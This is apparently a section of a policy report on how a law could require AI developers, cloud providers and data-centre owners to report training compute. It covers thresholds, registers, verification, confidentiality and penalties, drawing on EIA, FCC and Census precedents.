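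A law could add up all the computing capacity a company controls, much as EIA adds up the capacity of a plant's generators. That would cover capacity spread across a company's own buildings, but not capacity a developer rents from several providers. So the law would also need a trigger based on the total operations in a training run, wherever the chips are. Only the developer can report that total reliably.

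### Why a fixed number ages

In December 2026, Anthropic published data showing how little computation it had needed to train some of its recent models (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26. Even so, a law with that single threshold would have missed most of a leading developer's releases.

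Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

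David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that this is about one-hundredth of the level he associates with leading models, and that the cost of complying could fall on smaller developers. In October he wrote that an Anthropic draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

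McCandlish and Sacks may both be right, because a fixed threshold will miss powerful models as algorithms improve and cover small companies as better chips let them afford larger runs. With Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, a 90-day run of 10^25 operations needs about 184 chips and less than half a megawatt, so EIA's survey could miss the building even though the run exceeded Anthropic's proposed threshold. Sacks's objection carries less weight against a reporting duty, though, because he was criticizing a bill that would also regulate the models, and filling in a short form would burden a startup much less.

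Power thresholds age as well. NVIDIA cites a benchmark in which Rubin systems served one model at ten times the previous generation's output per megawatt. That is a vendor's figure for a single inference task, but with large gains of this kind, a megawatt reported one year represents more computing than a megawatt reported the year before. A threshold in operations per second has the opposite problem, because newer chips reach it with less power. The 2024 proposal's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would have required 150 megawatts of the older chips, but only about 14 megawatts of Rubin chips at 8-bit precision.

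Congress could write the duty to report into the statute and let the agency revise the compute threshold each year after public comment. The history of company ownership reporting suggests limiting that power, because an official who could raise the threshold without limit could exempt everyone. A law might let the agency lower the threshold freely but require Congress to approve any large increase. As in BIS's industrial base surveys, the agency could also require particular companies to report, whatever the size of their training runs. This would cover an efficient developer that stays below every threshold.

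### Does compute track risk?

Some critics doubt that any compute threshold can identify the dangerous models, because a developer can make up for less training by letting a model do more work on each question during inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that this could make the whole approach fail, since a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it. He also noted that many such techniques eventually stop helping. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that repeated attempts and longer reasoning could let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. The paper also lists other ways to stay under a threshold, such as reusing parts of an existing model, and finds that none of the regimes it compares attaches a duty to inference.

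Ord suggested two thresholds. A law could cover every model above 10^26 operations of initial training, and also any model above about 10^24 that its developer had trained further to benefit from heavy inference. That would close one gap, but an official would have to judge the purpose of the later training, which is much harder than counting operations.

The main argument for counting compute is that nobody has a better measure that a company can check in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules should ideally target dangerous development directly, but that this is intractable while people understand the dangers so poorly, so it uses large training runs as a proxy. A compute threshold also exempts people who are very unlikely to add to the risk, such as someone with a home computer.

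A crude proxy does less harm in a reporting law than in a ban, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold loses some staff time rather than the model itself. The greater danger is that officials will treat a missing report as evidence that nothing important is happening. *Beyond Training* describes thresholds as useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but not for governing what happens after training. A reporting form could therefore also cover inference compute, including the total that a developer uses internally.

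### A register of who must file

A compute regime would need a register like the Census Bureau's list of businesses to avoid Texas's trouble finding its data centers. The register would have to cover more than one kind of filer, because one company may not know everything about a training run.

| Filer | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Power supply, cooling, tenants' names | What chips the tenants installed |
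| Cloud provider | Number and type of chips, hours rented, customers | What the customer computed, or what it rented elsewhere |
| AI developer | Total operations and purpose of the run | How the provider's site works |

An agency could give each site a permanent code, as EIA does for power plants, and assign each large run a number that all three companies would put on their forms. Otherwise it might count the same chips three times, or miss that a developer had rented from two providers at once.

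The agency could compile much of its list without waiting for companies to come forward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes checking mandatory cluster reports against chip sales records. This should work better than in most industries because a few suppliers sell most of the advanced chips. If a supplier's records show 40,000 chips going to a company that reports only 30,000, an official can ask about the other 10,000. The company may have resold or stored them, but at 2.5 kilowatts each, they could also fill a 25-megawatt site.

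### Yearly forms and urgent ones

A compute regime could copy EIA's yearly inventory and monthly updates almost directly. It would require an annual form for every site and a short report when a cluster opens, changes owners or grows by a set percentage.

Training runs need faster reporting than a quarterly form provides. If a large site can finish a run in nine days, the form may arrive after the developer has released the model. The law could instead require developers to give notice before any run they expect to cross the threshold, and again when it finishes. Dean and Larsen suggest disclosures every two weeks. Congress would do best to put that schedule in the statute, because the budget office usually limits agencies to requiring reports once a quarter.

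Developers often change their plans or abandon training runs, so an early notice will sometimes be wrong. A correction period like the FCC's 30 days would let a developer update its estimate without admitting a violation.

### The engineer's signature

An FCC broadband filing carries two signatures, an executive's and an engineer's. The engineer's is particularly worth borrowing for AI, because an executive may sincerely certify an operation count without knowing how the staff calculated it.

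AI training has no equivalent of a professional engineer's license, so a compute law would have to define a qualified engineer by experience or by responsibility for the cluster.

The law would also have to define what the engineer is certifying. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 3 × 10^25 in later training. The total exceeds 10^26 only if both stages count. The developer may also have used substantial compute on failed experiments that taught it how to train the final model, and the law would have to say whether those count. If the definition leaves these choices open, two honest engineers could report very different totals for identical work.

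### Who could check the answers

Letting residents and rival companies check the data may be the most useful part of the FCC's system, but this would barely transfer to compute because they can't see inside a computing cluster. A compute regime would have to compare different companies' records instead.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to audit what a cloud provider sells to each customer. The provider collects its billing and usage records, calculates the operations using the same factors as the threshold formula, and checks that the jobs add up to the chip-hours it billed. A customer that rented 10,000 of the older chips for 30 days at 40 percent utilization would have performed about 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

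At 30 percent utilization, the total would fall to 7.8 × 10^24, so a modest error in the provider's estimate could change whether a customer was counted as crossing a 10^25 threshold. The number of chip-hours would be 7.2 million either way. A law could therefore set the provider's threshold in chip-hours, adjusted for chip type, and leave the count of operations to the developer.

Electricity use provides a second check. A site with 10,000 Rubin chips should draw about 25 megawatts when they are all busy, and the utility has its own meter. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Some training runs also draw too little power to stand out. According to the same paper, training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only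 150 kilowatts.

Detailed power measurements can show what kind of work chips are doing. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power use of NVIDIA's H200 chips about ten million times a second and used five-second recordings to tell training, inference and other work apart. They were right 97 percent of the time across 17 families of language models and 25 other workloads. An ordinary utility meter records far less detail, so an agency would need sensors inside the data center. No company filing one of the four older forms has had to accept anything as intrusive. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) proposes a classifier for the same task that is meant to be minimally invasive.

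These methods all start from a cluster the agency already knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data center's connection to the outside world, but its method doesn't look for undeclared clusters. To find those, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using satellite images, suppliers' documents and whistleblower reports. An agency could start with whistleblowers and suppliers, since they may still reveal a company that has divided its chips among many small sites.

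Independent auditors could do some of the checking. Anthropic has voluntarily published some measurements and plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data about its computing, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be unreliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. They were designing a system to verify that companies had slowed their research, and companies would have more reason to cheat under such a system than under a simple reporting duty.

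### Levels of confidentiality

Like the FCC and EIA, which publish some answers and withhold others, an agency collecting compute reports could sort them by the harm that disclosure would do:

- **Public:** who operates a site, where it is and roughly how much power it uses. Neighbors and utilities often know these things already.
- **For the agency's staff:** exact chip counts, customers' names and the size of each training run.
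- **For a few named officials:** weaknesses in a site's security, and test results suggesting that a model could help someone cause serious harm.

The last group has no close equivalent in the energy or broadband collections. Those collections include data that would help a competitor, such as a generator's heat rate, but a list of the least secure AI clusters would help a foreign intelligence service. An agency may be better off not collecting some of these details. It could instead inspect a company's security tests at the company's office and keep only its own conclusions.

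AI developers have trade secrets. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figure had a competitive downside, and said that labs usually keep such numbers secret. A rival that knew how much computation a model took could work out how efficient its developer had become. However, Kaplan's article was a response to similar data from OpenAI, which suggests that some of these secrets are less valuable than companies' usual secrecy implies.

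Maksimov argues that EIA can meet the concern by anonymizing and combining answers before publication. That is reasonable for 1,400 data centers, but it won't work for a handful of frontier developers, because rules like the p-percent rule would require an agency to withhold most of their totals. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that the Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October 2026, would instead require EIA to collect and publish comprehensive information about data centers, including who owns them.

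### Penalties in steps

Vindman's bill would also allow fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports, about 75 times EIA's current maximum. A company that valued its secrecy at $1 million would then be better off reporting if it saw a 0.3 percent chance of paying the maximum fine for a full year. Under EIA's current penalty, that chance would have to be about 20 percent.

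A large daily fine raises the problem left unresolved in *Morton Salt*, and it would be disproportionate for a small operator that forgot to file a form. The FCC's practice suggests starting with a warning and 30 days to file. The agency could then propose a penalty based on the size of the cluster, and set it higher for a false report than for a missing one. If a company still refused, a court could order it to answer. Dean and Larsen point out that real liability would also make a company's executives and board check its numbers more carefully.

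### Few filers and fast change

The Census Bureau can estimate a missing machine shop's answers from those of similar shops, but an agency collecting compute reports can't do the same for a frontier developer. If one of five leading companies refuses to report, the agency may lose the most important answer, and it can't assume that the missing company resembles the other four.

A small group of developers makes follow-up easier. The agency could assign an account manager to each one, as the Census Bureau does for selected large companies. The account managers would need enough technical knowledge to question a company's answers, or they would come to depend on the company to explain the numbers.

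AI also changes faster than the industries in the older surveys. A question about boilers can stay the same for decades, but a question about 16-bit operations can become misleading as soon as developers switch to 8-bit training. An ordinary clearance takes six to nine months, so a form could be out of date before the agency sends it out.

The agency could keep a fixed set of questions about sites, chips and power, and change a shorter set each year. The Annual Business Survey already varies its technology questions this way. A generic clearance like BIS's would speed up approval of the changes. Testing new questions on a few volunteers, as EIA did in its pilots, would also help.

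### One collection or two

Promising to use answers only for statistical purposes would encourage companies to be candid, but it could prevent the government from acting on an emergency. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gave testers workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. If the agency collected this answer under CIPSEA, an official who knowingly passed it to a regulator without the developer's consent could go to prison. Without that promise, the developer's lawyers might make the answer so vague that nobody noticed the danger.

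Congress could put all the questions on one regulatory form or set up two separate collections.

| | One regulatory collection | Separate statistical and regulatory collections |
|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | FCC broadband data | The Census Bureau and BIS, both in the Commerce Department |
| Can the government act on an answer? | Yes | Only on answers to the regulatory form |
| Likely candor | Lower | Higher on the statistical form |
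| Paperwork | One form | Some companies file twice |
| If an administration loses interest | Everything may end together | One collection may survive |

Compute reporting seems better suited to two collections than one, because its statistical and regulatory purposes need different respondents. EIA could collect electricity use from roughly 1,400 data centers under a pledge to use the answers only for statistics. A regulator could ask the few companies with the largest clusters and training runs about their models, and tell them plainly that it might act on the answers. The budget office might object to duplication, but most data centers would receive only EIA's form.

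The law lets a regulator give its records to a statistical agency, so EIA could take a site's power use from the regulatory form instead of asking the company again. But EIA couldn't give the regulator the confidential answers it collects. The regulator would have to ask the company for the information itself, and a clause protecting the company's copy of its EIA form would stop the regulator from demanding that copy.

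Because of this separation, EIA might receive a form from a 200-megawatt site that had never filed with the regulator and be unable to tell anyone. Congress could avoid this by keeping the register outside the statistical confidentiality pledge. If the name, location and approximate size of every large site were public, the regulator could identify companies that had failed to file without seeing any confidential answers.
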